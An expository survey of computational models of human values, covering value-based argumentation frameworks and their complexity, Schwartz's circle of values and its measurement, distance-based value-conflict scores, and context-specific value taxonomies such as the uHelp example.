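Atkinson and Bench-Capon connect arguments with values systematically by using a template: in circumstances R, we should perform action A, to reach new circumstances S, which will realise goal G, which will promote value V. They add 17 critical questions that an opponent can ask, such as whether the action would have these consequences, whether there is another way to promote the same value, and whether the action has a side effect that demotes a different value. An unfavourable answer becomes an attack on the original argument.

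A program can generate these arguments from a model of how actions change the world, which Atkinson and Bench-Capon call an action-based alternating transition system with values. The model contains a set of states, each described by the basic facts that hold in it, and a set of actions for each person or organisation involved. One function gives the state that results when everybody acts at once. Another function, δ(*q*, *q*′, *v*), is + if moving from state *q* to state *q*′ promotes value *v*, − if it demotes *v* and = if it leaves *v* unchanged. The model attaches values to moves because the same state can be a gain for one person and a loss for another. For example, ending up with $100 promotes wealth only if you had less before.

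Atkinson and Bench-Capon apply the model to speeding in Britain. The government can install speed cameras, educate drivers or do nothing. Assuming that drivers slow down and accidents fall, cameras promote life and compliance with the law but demote freedom, because they intrude on privacy. Education also promotes life and compliance, but it demotes the government's budget. If the ranking is budget, life, freedom, compliance, the government should install cameras. If life and freedom swap places, it should do nothing, because each of the other options demotes a value that ranks above both life and compliance.

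Budget ranks above life in this example only because Atkinson and Bench-Capon treat the lack of money as a hard constraint. The ranking is misleading because a government that cannot afford to educate drivers looks the same in the model as one that cares more about money than lives. Removing education from the available actions would have been more accurate.

The drivers' response also matters, since cameras save no lives if everyone keeps speeding. In the speed-camera model, Atkinson and Bench-Capon assume that drivers will respond as hoped. *Taking Account of the Actions of Others in Value-based Reasoning* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2018) gives a method that uses only the decision-maker's own beliefs and preferences, without assumptions about other people's.

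The model can also solve the farmer's river-crossing puzzle, even though it considers only one move at a time. The farmer ranks keeping the chicken and the seeds first, making progress second, and enjoying the dog's company third. Ferrying the chicken back demotes progress, but Atkinson and Bench-Capon stipulate that it does so less than returning to an earlier position does. At the critical moment, every other move either repeats a position or lets the dog eat the chicken, so the farmer takes the chicken back. This works because the modellers knew that a backward step might be necessary and defined progress accordingly. *Taking the Long View* adds arguments about longer-term consequences, which the original template could not express.

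### The link between values and goals

*States, goals and values* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2016) distinguishes a value, a goal and a specific way of meeting the goal. Someone who walks into a bar on a hot day might say that they want to be happier (the value), to quench their thirst (the goal) or to have a pint of lager (the way of meeting it). Atkinson and Bench-Capon's earlier transition model blurred these levels. A goal was just a combination of basic facts, so there was only one way to achieve it, and the plus and minus signs on the moves had no explanation.

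In the revised model, rules define when a goal holds, so either water or lager can quench a thirst. Atkinson and Bench-Capon then distinguish four kinds of goal by comparing the current state with the target state:

| Kind of goal | Now | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | False | True |
| Remedy | True | False |
| Maintenance | True | True |
| Avoidance | False | False |

Rules of the following kind replace the bare plus and minus signs, where *g* is an achievement goal:

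affects(*v*, *q*, *q*′, +) if holds(*g*, *q*, false) and holds(*g*, *q*′, true)

A move promotes the value if the goal did not hold before the move and holds afterwards. People can have different rules, which show exactly where they disagree about what promotes a value. *Arguments about Values* (Verheij, 2013) takes a related approach that lets people argue, within the framework, about whether accepting an argument promotes a value.

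These rules record a link between a goal and a value without explaining it. Someone has to decide that quenching thirst promotes happiness, and when. Atkinson and Bench-Capon mention a person who wants to visit New Orleans but not to live there. Such a rule compares only two states, so it cannot represent when the visit has lasted long enough unless the modeller includes the length of the stay in each state's description.

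Other researchers define the link in the opposite direction. According to Morgan and Wyner, Tomasz Zurek and Michail Mokkas define an abstract goal as promoting values to a certain extent, and a material goal as a situation that achieves this. This definition makes it easier to ask how well a particular goal serves a value, but it requires degrees of promotion, which a plus or minus sign cannot express.

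### How hard it is to check every ranking

When the modeller knows the audience's ranking, a program can quickly work out which arguments to accept. This is harder when the ranking is unknown, because *k* values can be ranked from first to last in *k*! ways, which is 120 for five values and 3,628,800 for ten.

In 2004 Paul Dunne and Bench-Capon proved that deciding whether an argument is subjectively acceptable is NP-complete. A program can quickly check whether a given ranking makes the argument acceptable, but unless P = NP, no method can quickly find one that does in every case. Deciding whether an argument is objectively acceptable is co-NP-complete. A single ranking under which the argument fails proves that it is not objectively acceptable, and a program can check that ranking quickly.

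Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider (2011), in *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation*, show why the search is difficult with an example about city planning. Arguments *a* and *b* concern sustainability, *c* and *d* economics, and *e* and *f* traffic. To find a ranking that makes *a* acceptable, we have to follow a chain of attacks:

- *b* attacks *a*, and no ranking can prevent this because they have the same value. Only *d* attacks *b*, so economics must rank above sustainability.
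- *c* attacks *d*, and they also have the same value. Only *f* attacks *c*, so traffic must rank above economics.
- Nothing attacks *f*, so the chain ends.

Only one of the six rankings works, and it puts sustainability last, even though *a* is an argument about sustainability. Ranking an argument's own value first is therefore not a reliable shortcut.

Kim and colleagues also studied which restrictions make the problem easier. Dunne had already proved that it stays hard when up to three arguments share a value, even if the attacks form a tree, and had conjectured that it becomes easy with at most two. Kim and colleagues disproved the conjecture by translating a standard hard problem, 3SAT, into arguments. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each with three ways to satisfy it, can all be satisfied without contradiction. Defending one particular argument requires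 choosing a way to satisfy each condition, and contradictory choices attack each other. A suitable ranking of the values exists exactly when all the conditions can be satisfied together.

| Restriction on the framework | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Every argument has its own value | Trivial |
| At most two arguments per value, and only one attack between arguments with the same value | Hard |
| At most two arguments per value, and the arguments divide into two groups with no attacks inside either group | Polynomial time |
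| At most three arguments per value, and the attacks form a tree | Hard |
| The extended graph has bounded treewidth | Linear time |

The extended graph in the last row connects two arguments if one attacks the other or if they share a value. Shared values matter because how a value is ranked affects every argument that has it. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. The linear-time result comes from a general theorem, and Kim and colleagues say the resulting algorithm leaves much room for improvement.

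Morgan and Wyner go too far in saying that the hardness result for two arguments per value limits the use of these frameworks in realistic scenarios. If at most two arguments share a value, a framework with 100 arguments must have at least 50 values. Bench-Capon instead expects many arguments and few values, and thinks that two values are enough for many disputes. If the number of values stays fixed, the time needed to check every ranking grows only in proportion to the size of the framework. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's model of Pierson v Post and similar cases has about two dozen arguments and five values, so a program needs to check at most 120 rankings.

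Ten values are manageable in a small framework, though Kim and colleagues call checking all the rankings impractical. At a million rankings per second, the check would take less than four seconds. Twenty values would take about 77,000 years at that speed, so a modeller who used all 56 values in Schwartz's survey could not rely on brute force. A search that avoids brute force might still be quick, because a typical framework may be easier than the worst case. Bench-Capon also notes that a program tracing a line of attacks back from an argument can stop when it returns to a value it has already left. A modeller who knows how the participants rank their values needs only one calculation per participant.

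### Recent extensions

Bench-Capon's framework gives each argument exactly one value, and *An Extension-based Approach for Computing and Verifying Preferences in Abstract Argumentation* mentions later frameworks that allow several. *Semi-Abstract Value-Based Argumentation Framework* (Jeromela, 2019) attaches values to the logical formulas that state each argument's claim. But Jeromela found that propositional logic, which combines whole statements with words like "and" and "not", could not adequately express a moral dilemma about self-driving cars.

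A more substantial extension concerns attacks whose success depends on the circumstances. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *From Contexts to Values*, give the example of a safety argument that defeats a cost argument during an incident but not during routine planning. One explanation is that people rank safety higher during an incident. Sadowski and Chudziak ask when a change in ranking alone can explain such differences, with each argument keeping the same value throughout.

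Sometimes no value rankings can explain which attacks succeed in different contexts. Suppose *x* attacks *y*, *y* attacks *z* and *z* attacks *x*, and all three attacks succeed in one context. Then no argument's value can rank above its attacker's, and because the attacks form a cycle, all three values must be the same. An attack between arguments with the same value always succeeds. If the attack of *x* on *y* fails in another context, no pair of rankings can explain both contexts, although a ranking could explain either one alone.

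Sadowski and Chudziak's algorithm looks for such contradictions in polynomial time. It starts by giving every argument its own value and merges values only when it has to. If two arguments end up with the same value and an attack between them fails in any context, no set of rankings fits.

The researchers also measured how often rankings can explain small patterns of attacks. With three arguments, rankings could explain 54.9% of all possible patterns in one context, 10.5% in two contexts and 1.5% in three. With five arguments and two contexts, they could explain only about 0.003% of randomly generated patterns. Real disputes are not random, so these figures don't measure how often rankings fail in practice. But rankings rule out many patterns, so the theory makes predictions that could easily turn out to be false. To test them, a researcher could record which attacks people treat as successful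 in several contexts, then use the algorithm to find out whether any set of rankings fits.

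## Values as positions in a measured structure of motives

Someone who models a dispute as a set of arguments chooses which values to include, and another modeller may choose differently. Psychologists instead try to measure which values people hold and how those values are related. Software engineers often borrow Shalom Schwartz's theory, in which a small set of motives underlies the values of people in every culture. People differ in how much each motive matters to them, but according to the theory, the pattern of compatible and opposing motives is the same for everyone.

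The motives come from three requirements of human life. People have bodily needs, they have to coordinate with one another, and their groups have to survive. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, derives conformity, for example, from the need to restrain impulses that would hurt others and break up the group. There are ten basic values, which Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, split into 19 narrower ones:

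| Value | Aim | Narrower values | Broad group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Thought; action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Unchanged | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Unchanged | Between openness and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Unchanged | Self-enhancement |
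| Power | Control over people and resources | Dominance; resources; face | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability | Personal; societal | Conservation |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking rules | Rules; interpersonal | Conservation |
| Tradition | Keeping cultural and religious customs | Tradition; humility | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to you | Caring; dependability | Self-transcendence |
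| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance | Self-transcendence |

The rows follow the order of a circle, so universalism at the bottom is next to self-direction at the top. Neighbouring values have similar motives. Achievement is next to power because seeking success for yourself tends to increase your authority over others. It is opposite benevolence because seeking success also tends to get in the way of helping people. Openness to change is opposite conservation because seeking novelty undermines old customs. Face, the protection of one's public image, lies on the border between power and security, and humility lies between conservation and self-transcendence.

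Schwartz compares the circle of values to the colour wheel, which people can divide into as many named colours as they find useful. A finer division sometimes explains more. A single score for security would have hidden the finding that, in Italy, Spain and Germany, people who valued the security of society tended to think that immigration did harm, while valuing personal safety made no difference.

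Nobody can prove that the list is complete. Researchers in 18 countries added items they thought the list had missed in their own cultures. The new items correlated with the existing ones as expected, and no eleventh value appeared.

### From questionnaires to a map

Schwartz first derived the order of the circle by asking which values would conflict if somebody tried to act on both at once. Researchers then test the order against questionnaires:

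1. Many people rate the same list of items, such as "wealth" or "equality".
2. The researchers calculate the correlation between each pair of items. It is positive if people who rate one item higher than others do also tend to rate the second one higher.
3. A program places the items on a flat map, with highly correlated items close together and the least correlated ones far apart. This is called multidimensional scaling.
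4. The researchers draw borders around the items meant to measure each value, and check whether the regions come in the predicted order.

A flat map of 48 items has to represent 1,128 correlations, so it can't match them all exactly. A number called stress measures the misfit, where 0 means a perfect match.

Schwartz and colleagues tested the 19 values on 6,059 people, in 15 samples from 10 countries. They discarded nine of their 57 items after a separate statistical analysis and mapped the rest. In 80% of the samples, at least 17 of the 19 values had their own region on the map. The mapping program started from a layout based on the theory, which could have biased the result, but other starting positions led to very similar maps. Nearly two-thirds of the participants were students, so the samples don't represent whole populations.

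The maps contradicted the theory in one place. Benevolence and universalism were swapped in all 15 samples, except that tolerance, one part of universalism, stayed next to self-direction in three of them. The four broad groups matched the theory better, with each of the 19 values falling in or beside its predicted group in every sample.

Schwartz reports support for the circle from samples in 67 nations. The theory also predicts that when something else correlates with values, the correlation will be highest for one value and fall steadily in both directions around the circle. Schwartz tested this with the ages of 35,030 people in 20 countries. Going around the circle from tradition, the correlations with age are 0.33 for tradition, 0.32 for conformity, 0.26 for security, −0.09 for power, −0.26 for achievement, −0.33 for hedonism, −0.37 for stimulation, −0.08 for self-direction, 0.15 for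 universalism and 0.13 for benevolence.

Ten unrelated values would be very unlikely to produce such a regular pattern. The only exception is that universalism scores slightly above benevolence, and the exception disappears if the two swap places, as they did on the 2012 maps. But a difference of 0.02 is too small to settle their order.

### Scoring one person

The Portrait Values Questionnaire measures values indirectly. Respondents read portraits of people, for example somebody who wants to be rich and own expensive things, and rate how much like them each person is, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). A respondent's score for each value is their average rating of the portraits for that value. Researchers then usually centre the scores by subtracting the respondent's average rating across all the portraits.

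Suppose two people fill in a short version of the questionnaire, with two portraits for each of four values. The first person's average ratings for the four values are 5.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 2.5, so their overall average is 4.5. The second person rates every portrait one point lower.

| Value | First person | Centred | Second person | Centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 5.5 | +1 | 4.5 | +1 |
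| Security | 4.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Benevolence | 5.5 | +1 | 4.5 | +1 |
| Power | 2.5 | −2 | 1.5 | −2 |

After centring, the two people have the same profile. Each person's centred scores add up to zero, so one score can rise only if others fall. If the first person later rates power at 4.5 and changes nothing else, the average rises to 5. Power goes up to −0.5, but self-direction and benevolence drop to +0.5 and security drops to −0.5, even though the person cares about those three values as much as before.

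Schwartz defends centring because people use rating scales differently, and some give high marks to everything. He also argues that behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, so researchers should measure their relative importance. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, reply that the average that centring removes can be informative. Somebody who gives every value a low rating may just care less about guiding principles. Among 54,673 adults in 29 European countries, people with a higher average rating were somewhat more likely to feel that their life had a direction (correlation of 0.22).

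Centred scores can also cause problems when a program uses them as weights in a sum. Security would get a weight of zero, although the first person rated it between "somewhat like me" and "like me". Power would get a negative weight, so the program would treat any gain in power as a loss. But a negative centred score only means that a value matters less to the person than their values do on average, not that they oppose it.

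Centring affects correlations too. If ten scores always add up to zero and vary equally, their average correlation has to be −1/9, or about −0.11. In the European data, the raw scores had an average correlation of 0.27. 98% of the pairs correlated positively, and the lowest correlation was −0.04. So people who care more than others about one value usually care at least slightly more about its opposite, and the strong negative correlations between opposites appear only after centring.

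This doesn't make the circle an artefact of centring, because the map depends on which correlations are higher than others. Borg and Bardi found the circle with both raw and centred scores, with almost identical stress (0.038 and 0.039). Centring does make the circle rounder. When they forced the values onto a perfect circle, the stress was 0.101 for raw scores and 0.045 for centred ones.

### Distance as a conflict score

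If opposite values conflict, a program can estimate the conflict between two values by measuring how far apart they are. Pfister, Breu and Vierhauser (2026), in *HM-Req*, do this for systems that monitor people, such as factory robots that need to know where the workers are. Each person affected by a planned feature picks one of the 56 items in Schwartz's original survey and explains the choice. The program takes the distance between two items *a* and *b* on Schwartz's map,

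d(*a*, *b*) = √((*x*ₐ − *x*_b)² + (*y*ₐ − *y*_b)²)

and rescales the distances so that the scores run from 0 (no conflict) to 1 (maximum conflict).

In one example, a factory plans to track workers by GPS in dangerous areas. A worker who doesn't want to be identified picks freedom. A manager who wants to know who was responsible for an accident picks authority, and the product owner, who wants to protect the workers, picks health. Freedom and authority score 0.55, which is in the top quarter of all possible scores, so the program flags the pair for discussion. Authority and health score about 0.27.

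Schwartz's map comes from a method that uses only the order of the correlations, so its distances don't measure amounts of conflict, and they don't mean that the first pair conflicts twice as much as the second. Pfister and colleagues, who had no access to Schwartz's data, call the score a naive baseline and warn that a low score doesn't rule out a conflict.

The position of health is especially doubtful. Schwartz and colleagues examined maps from 255 samples and found health far from the other security items in 45% of them, which suggests that the meaning of health varies between cultures. The score of 0.27 might therefore be quite different on a map made from the factory's own workforce.

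The score also uses a map of motives to predict disagreements between people, but people with the same motive can still disagree. If two managers both pick authority, the distance between their values is zero, but they may be fighting for control of the same team. Pfister and colleagues asked 17 researchers and engineers about the tool, and all but one thought it could be useful. They have not yet compared its scores with conflicts in real projects.

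### From correlation to conflict

Two values can be far apart on the map without clashing in a particular decision, because a clash depends on the options. Suppose the factory stored the workers' positions in a sealed log that a manager could open only after an accident. The manager could still find out who was responsible, and nobody would identify the workers the rest of the time. Freedom and authority would still score 0.55, because the score depends on the values people pick, not on how the system works.

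Differences between groups can also make values correlate negatively. Older people give more priority to tradition (a correlation with age of 0.33) and less to stimulation (−0.37). If age were the only link between these values, their correlation would be 0.33 × −0.37, or about −0.12, even if nobody had experienced a conflict between them.

A better test is whether the circle describes individuals. Borg and Bardi used unfolding, which places respondents on the same map as the values. Each person's point goes near the values they rate highly and far from the others, and the method doesn't assume a circle. They applied it to five samples of between 69 and 2,261 people from Britain, the United States and Iran. Fitting the raw ratings required a third dimension, which mostly recorded each person's average rating. The values themselves lay almost in a plane and formed a circle in every sample,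 with the broad groups opposite each other as predicted. This is good evidence that the opposition exists within individuals' priorities, and not only in comparisons between different kinds of people.

However, giving one value priority over another does not mean that the two conflict. Schwartz accepts that people pursue competing values, but not in a single act, only in different acts, at different times and in different settings. This restriction seems too strong, since someone who walks an old pilgrimage route through an unfamiliar country can serve both tradition and stimulation in one act. Elsewhere Schwartz says only that pursuing one value is likely to obstruct its opposite, which is easier to defend.

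Schwartz has evidence that opposite values can compete within one decision. In a game where 90 students divided money with a partner, 87% of students who rated benevolence high and power low chose to cooperate, compared with 35–43% in the other groups. The game was a favourable test because cooperating meant giving up money so that the partner got more. A distance score can help identify which values to ask about, but finding an actual conflict requires comparing the options.

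### Comparing countries

A programmer may also want to use average scores from different countries. This requires measurement invariance, which means that people with the same values answer in the same way wherever they live. Researchers test it by modelling each answer as

answer = intercept + loading × strength of the value + error

The loading says how strongly the answer responds to the value, and the intercept is the answer expected at the value's zero point. There are three levels of invariance:

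- **Configural:** the same items measure the same values in every country.
- **Metric:** the loadings are also equal, so researchers can compare how values relate to other things, such as age.
- **Scalar:** the intercepts are equal as well, so researchers can compare averages.

Suppose people in one country are embarrassed to admit that they want to be rich, so they rate that portrait a point lower than people elsewhere who value power just as much. The country's average for power will then be too low, and the survey will show a difference in values that doesn't exist.

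According to *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, several studies of the 21-item Portrait Values Questionnaire used in the European Social Survey could distinguish only seven values and had to merge some neighbouring ones. Eldad Davidov and colleagues found metric invariance for the seven, but not scalar invariance, so comparisons of country averages may be meaningless.

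Defenders of the theory can answer that merging neighbours is harmless, since the circle is continuous and every division of it is somewhat arbitrary. They can also point to better questionnaires. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) compares four of them. Reliability here measures how well the answers about one value agree, with a maximum of 1, and the last column shows how often all ten values had their own region on the map.

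| Questionnaire | Items | Average reliability | Samples with ten separate values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey | 57 | 0.61 | 30% |
| Portrait questionnaire, 40 portraits | 40 | 0.64 | 44% |
| Portrait questionnaire, 21 portraits | 21 | 0.57 | 79% |
| Revised portrait questionnaire | 57 | 0.77 | 80% |

The 21-portrait version does well in the last column partly because its samples were larger and came from richer countries, and both make the values easier to separate. But it measures most values with only two portraits, which makes it less reliable. That matters more when a machine has to model one person, so the revised version is a better choice for that purpose. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested the revised version on 9,590 people in China and found that it measured all 19 values consistently.

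If neighbouring values on a continuous circle can merge or swap places without counting against the theory, only the larger pattern can be tested, such as whether conservation is opposite openness to change. That pattern has held up well. It is also the part of the theory that doesn't depend on comparing averages, and Schwartz and colleagues did not try to compare the importance of values across countries in their 2012 study.

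Another response is to relax the test from exact invariance, which requires identical loadings or intercepts in every country, to approximate invariance, which allows small differences. This is reasonable if those differences are much smaller than the gaps between countries that researchers want to explain.

All four questionnaires omit context by design, because Schwartz defines values as goals that hold across situations. He accepts that people's priorities at work or with family may vary around their general ones, and says researchers can measure this by changing the instructions. A team choosing a camera setting could therefore ask its members what matters to them at work. The answers would give the program better priorities, but it would still need information about what each value means for a camera.

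## Values as concepts defined for each context

A questionnaire can show how much a team cares about fairness, but not what the team considers fair. Osman and d'Inverno therefore let the people concerned define fairness for their own setting, and they expect different groups to define it differently.

A value word without further definition can support opposite decisions. Tzeng and Dignum describe a factory that pollutes a region but brings it jobs. Both its defenders and its opponents appeal to the good of the community. Written instructions have the same weakness. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) imagine a student who asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam. The chatbot has been instructed to be helpful, but that doesn't settle what it should do. Giving the answers would help the student pass, refusing would help the student learn, and explaining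 the concepts would do some of each.

Osman and d'Inverno also draw on their own fieldwork. Firefighters in Costa Rica named very different values from firefighters in Catalonia. Doctors at a Barcelona hospital began with their profession's four standard values (autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice), and others, such as pain control and cost efficiency, came up in discussion. This evidence comes from conversations, so it is stronger evidence that groups use different words than that they have different motives.

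### The value taxonomy

Osman and d'Inverno model values as a graph, V = (N, E, I), which they call a value taxonomy. N is a set of nodes, each of which is either a label, meaning a word such as "fairness", or a property, meaning a condition that a program can check. E is a set of arrows from more general nodes to more specific ones. The importance function I gives each node a number or leaves its importance undefined. In their examples, the numbers range from −1, for a value that a community opposes, to 1, for one of the utmost importance.

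The graph is directed and acyclic, so following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. A node can have several parents. Equal treatment, for example, is a more specific form of both social justice and equality. Properties appear only at the ends of branches, where they ground the labels above them.

The main example is the neighbours' help app, which is called uHelp. The first community to use it, single parents in Barcelona, took fairness to mean balanced give and take, because they didn't want greedy members who always ask and never offer. A later community consisted of volunteers who help older people. It wanted the older members to feel free to ask without volunteering, so it took fairness to mean an even workload among the volunteers. The taxonomy for both communities looks like this:

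- Fairness
  - Reciprocity
    - Balanced give and take
      - *p*₁: members ask for help no more often than they offer it
      - *p*₂: members ask for help no more often than others choose them to give it
  - Fair treatment
    - Balanced division of labour
      - *p*₃: volunteers do roughly equal numbers of tasks
    - Fitting reward (no property yet)

Even a single reading of fairness leaves choices to make. Under *p*₂, people who keep offering help but are never chosen can't ask for help themselves. Counting offers, as *p*₁ does, solves that problem.

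Writing a property down as a formula also exposes mistakes that nobody could find in the word "fairness" alone. Osman and d'Inverno say that members shouldn't ask for more help than they volunteer, but their formula for *p*₁ requires requests divided by offers to be *greater* than 1, and the score rises as a member asks for more. An app that used this formula would favour the greedy members the single parents wanted to stop. The inequality should point the other way, as it does in the list above.

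### Why importance is an average

In a coherent taxonomy, a parent's importance follows from the importance of its children. Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, accept that people aren't always coherent, but think that software can be and can help people become more so. They want the rule that combines the children's numbers to have three features:

- **Symmetry:** the order of the children makes no difference.
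- **Idempotence:** if all the children have the same importance, the parent has it too.
- **Monotonicity:** raising a child's importance never lowers the parent's.

Suppose a parent has two children, with importance 0.2 and 0.8. If both children were at 0.2, the parent would be at 0.2 by idempotence. Raising one child to 0.8 can't lower the parent, so the parent is at least 0.2. If both children were at 0.8, the parent would be at 0.8, and lowering one of them can't raise it, so the parent is at most 0.8. The parent's importance therefore lies between those of its least and most important children, which makes the rule a kind of average.

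The mean, which Osman and d'Inverno use in their examples, satisfies all three requirements, but so do the median and the maximum. If a factory rates "no deaths" at 1 and "no bruises" at 0.1, the mean puts safety at 0.55, which seems too low for a value that includes preventing deaths. The maximum puts it at 1.

Coherence also lets a program fill in missing numbers. Suppose a parent's number is the mean of its two children's. If the parent is at 0.6 and one child is at 0.8, the other must be at 0.4. Answers that put the parent at 0.9 and one child at 0.5 can't fit together, because the other child would have to be at 1.3, which is off the scale.

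### One app, two communities

A context-based taxonomy has the same nodes and arrows as the general taxonomy but its own importance function, *I*꜀, for the context *c*. Existing concepts that are irrelevant in that context have an importance of zero. Any new concept needed for the context is first added to the general taxonomy.

In Osman and d'Inverno's example, the community that helps older people gives *p*₁ and *p*₂ an importance of 0 and *p*₃ an importance of 0.9. A program that follows their algorithm over the whole graph gets these results:

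| Node | How the program gets its importance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced give and take | Mean of 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Reciprocity | Same as its only child | 0 |
| Balanced division of labour | Same as its only child | 0.9 |
| Fair treatment | Mean of the children with a number | 0.9 |
| Fitting reward | No number of its own, so it takes its parent's | 0.9 |
| Fairness | Mean of 0 and 0.9 | 0.45 |

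Osman and d'Inverno, however, cut every branch that leads only to properties of zero importance, which leaves a single chain from fairness down to *p*₃, and they say that the upper nodes inherit the 0.9. That would be right if the program cut the branches before averaging, but their procedure averages first and treats the cutting as an optional step for display, so fairness should stay at 0.45.

The two results differ because zero can mean two things. If it means that a property is irrelevant in a context, the property should drop out of the average, and fairness gets 0.9. If it means that the property applies but the community considers it unimportant, the property should count as zero in the average, and fairness gets 0.45. Balanced give and take is irrelevant to a community that doesn't expect its older members to volunteer, so 0.9 is the better figure here.

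Leaving *p*₁ and *p*₂ undefined wouldn't help, because the algorithm fills gaps from neighbouring nodes. It would copy the 0.9 from fair treatment to reciprocity and then down to both properties. The model needs a separate mark for "does not apply here".

The ambiguity affects the single parents too. In a later version of the example, they rate *p*₁ at 0.8, *p*₂ at 0 and *p*₃ at 0.7. If the program first removes *p*₂, fairness gets (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75. If it keeps *p*₂, balanced give and take falls to 0.4 and fairness to 0.55. Fairness would matter less to the single parents only because the graph still contains a way of counting that they rejected.

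The same problem arises when a program scores a community's behaviour. Osman and d'Inverno multiply each property's importance by how far the community satisfies it, add the results and divide by the number of properties. In their example, *p*₁ has an importance of 1 and a satisfaction of 0.5, and *p*₃ has an importance of 0.5 and a satisfaction of 0.9. The score is (0.5 + 0.45)/2 = 0.475. Dividing by two leaves out *p*₂, so zero means "irrelevant" in this calculation. Counting *p*₂ would reduce the score to about 0.32.

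### What the model leaves open

All these calculations require a measure of how important each property is in the context. Osman and d'Inverno's algorithm gets this from a function named GetImportance, which they leave to future work. Asking people takes a lot of effort, and learning the numbers from behaviour is prone to error. The February 2026 revision of their shorter paper still lists learning the importance of values, the relations between them and their properties as challenges.

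In uHelp, the community agrees on the concepts, and engineers write the properties that turn them into conditions. The volunteers agreed on an even workload, but the engineers decide how much unevenness is still fair when they write *p*₃. They measure the difference Δ between the actual division of tasks and a perfectly even one, and choose a threshold ε. When Δ is below ε, the degree of satisfaction is 1 − Δ/ε. If Δ is 0.1, a threshold of 0.2 gives 0.5, and a threshold of 0.4 gives 0.75.

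The model gives even less detail on how a system recognises its context. Osman and d'Inverno define a context as a set of properties, and the system is in that context when all of them hold. A system can therefore be in two contexts at once. A grandmother who is raising a child alone could belong to both uHelp communities, and the definition doesn't determine which reading of fairness should apply to her.

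A community's official definition of a value may also differ from what its members think. *Understanding value change* (van de Poel, 2022) discusses Cristina Bicchieri's work on groups in which everybody dislikes a norm but follows it because they believe the others approve. People meeting to define fairness could likewise settle on a definition that most of them privately reject.

### Five kinds of value change

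Values can change over time as well as differ between groups. Van de Poel (2018) proposed a taxonomy of such changes in *Design for value change*, and Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023) give examples of five kinds in *Value Change and Technological Design*. The last column of this table shows how Osman and d'Inverno's graph could record each kind.

| Change | Example | In the graph |
|---|---|---|
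| A new value emerges | Sustainability, as environmental problems grew | A new label |
| A value becomes relevant to a technology | Health, after studies found that wind turbine noise can harm people living nearby | Importance rises from zero |
| A value changes in priority | The safety of cyclists and pedestrians, in car design | Importance changes |
| A value changes in meaning | Privacy, from a room of one's own to control over data | New labels under the old one |
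| A value gets a new specification | Animal welfare, when the European Union outlawed battery cages | A new property |

Osman and d'Inverno correctly say that their model covers all five kinds of change in van de Poel's scheme. But the scheme distinguishes a change in relevance from a change in priority, while the graph represents both as a change in one number, importance. This is why an importance of zero has two meanings.

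The distinctions also depend on how the modeller describes a value. Van Der Weij and colleagues note that the change in car design could also count as a new specification of safety, one that includes people outside the car.

A program can easily miss a change in a value's meaning. People found Google Glass, a pair of smart glasses, intrusive even when it wasn't collecting information, so it would have passed a test that checked only for data collection. Sadowski and Chudziak's algorithm could help detect such changes, because when no value rankings fit two contexts, something other than priorities must differ between them.

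Most of these changes conflict less with Schwartz's theory than they seem to. As van de Poel points out, the theory allows the ten basic values to change only in importance. But sustainability could be a new label under universalism, which already includes care for nature. The ten basic values would then stay the same while the concepts below them changed. A program needs those lower concepts to test an option.

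Designers who can't predict how values will change can look for an option that does reasonably well under several sets of values. Van Der Weij and colleagues call this value robustness and suggest choosing the option with the best average score. If the weight of privacy in the camera example might turn out to be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, the blurred picture has the best average score at 6, compared with 5.5 for the clear picture and 5 for turning the camera off.

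### Richer models of value

The uHelp properties only require counting, but many value words require more. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that judging whether an action is helpful means working out what the other person wants to achieve and whether the action served that aim. Judging whether a research paper is novel means comparing it with what its field already knows. Philosophers call such concepts thick because they both describe and evaluate, unlike thin concepts such as "better", which only evaluate.

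Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to model human decisions in three stages:

1. **Evaluate:** a separate procedure for each value scores or ranks the options.
2. **Commensurate:** another procedure combines the results into a ranking that suits the context, with gaps where the person can't compare two options.
3. **Decide:** a final procedure chooses an action using that ranking, even if it has gaps.

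For the video link, the first stage would assess each camera setting for privacy and awareness. The second stage might give privacy more weight during a lunch break than during a meeting, and the third would pick a setting. Osman and d'Inverno's graph could include thick concepts, since it allows properties of any complexity, but somebody would still have to write the procedure that recognises helpfulness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models could supply rough versions, because these models have learned how people use such words.

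Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman use a language model to interview people about their values. Edelman and colleagues describe one case from these interviews, in which a Christian girl considering an abortion asks ChatGPT for advice. A survey of preferences would divide participants by the advice they favour, and an open question might collect slogans such as "pro-life" and "pro-choice". The interviews instead bring out what participants would pay attention to when choosing a reply, such as whether it is kind or supportive. In this approach, values are criteria that people use in choosing and that aren't merely a means to something else, so acquiring wealth wouldn't normally count.

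The results form a moral graph, in which an arrow from one value to another records the judgement that the second is wiser in a given context. Arrows in a value taxonomy show only which concept is more specific, so they can't record that one definition improves on another. For example, the change from *p*₂ to *p*₁ in uHelp improved the definition by taking account of volunteers whom nobody chose. But a moral graph, unlike a value taxonomy, has no checkable conditions for its values. It may record that a reply should be kind, but the system that uses it must still judge which replies are kind.

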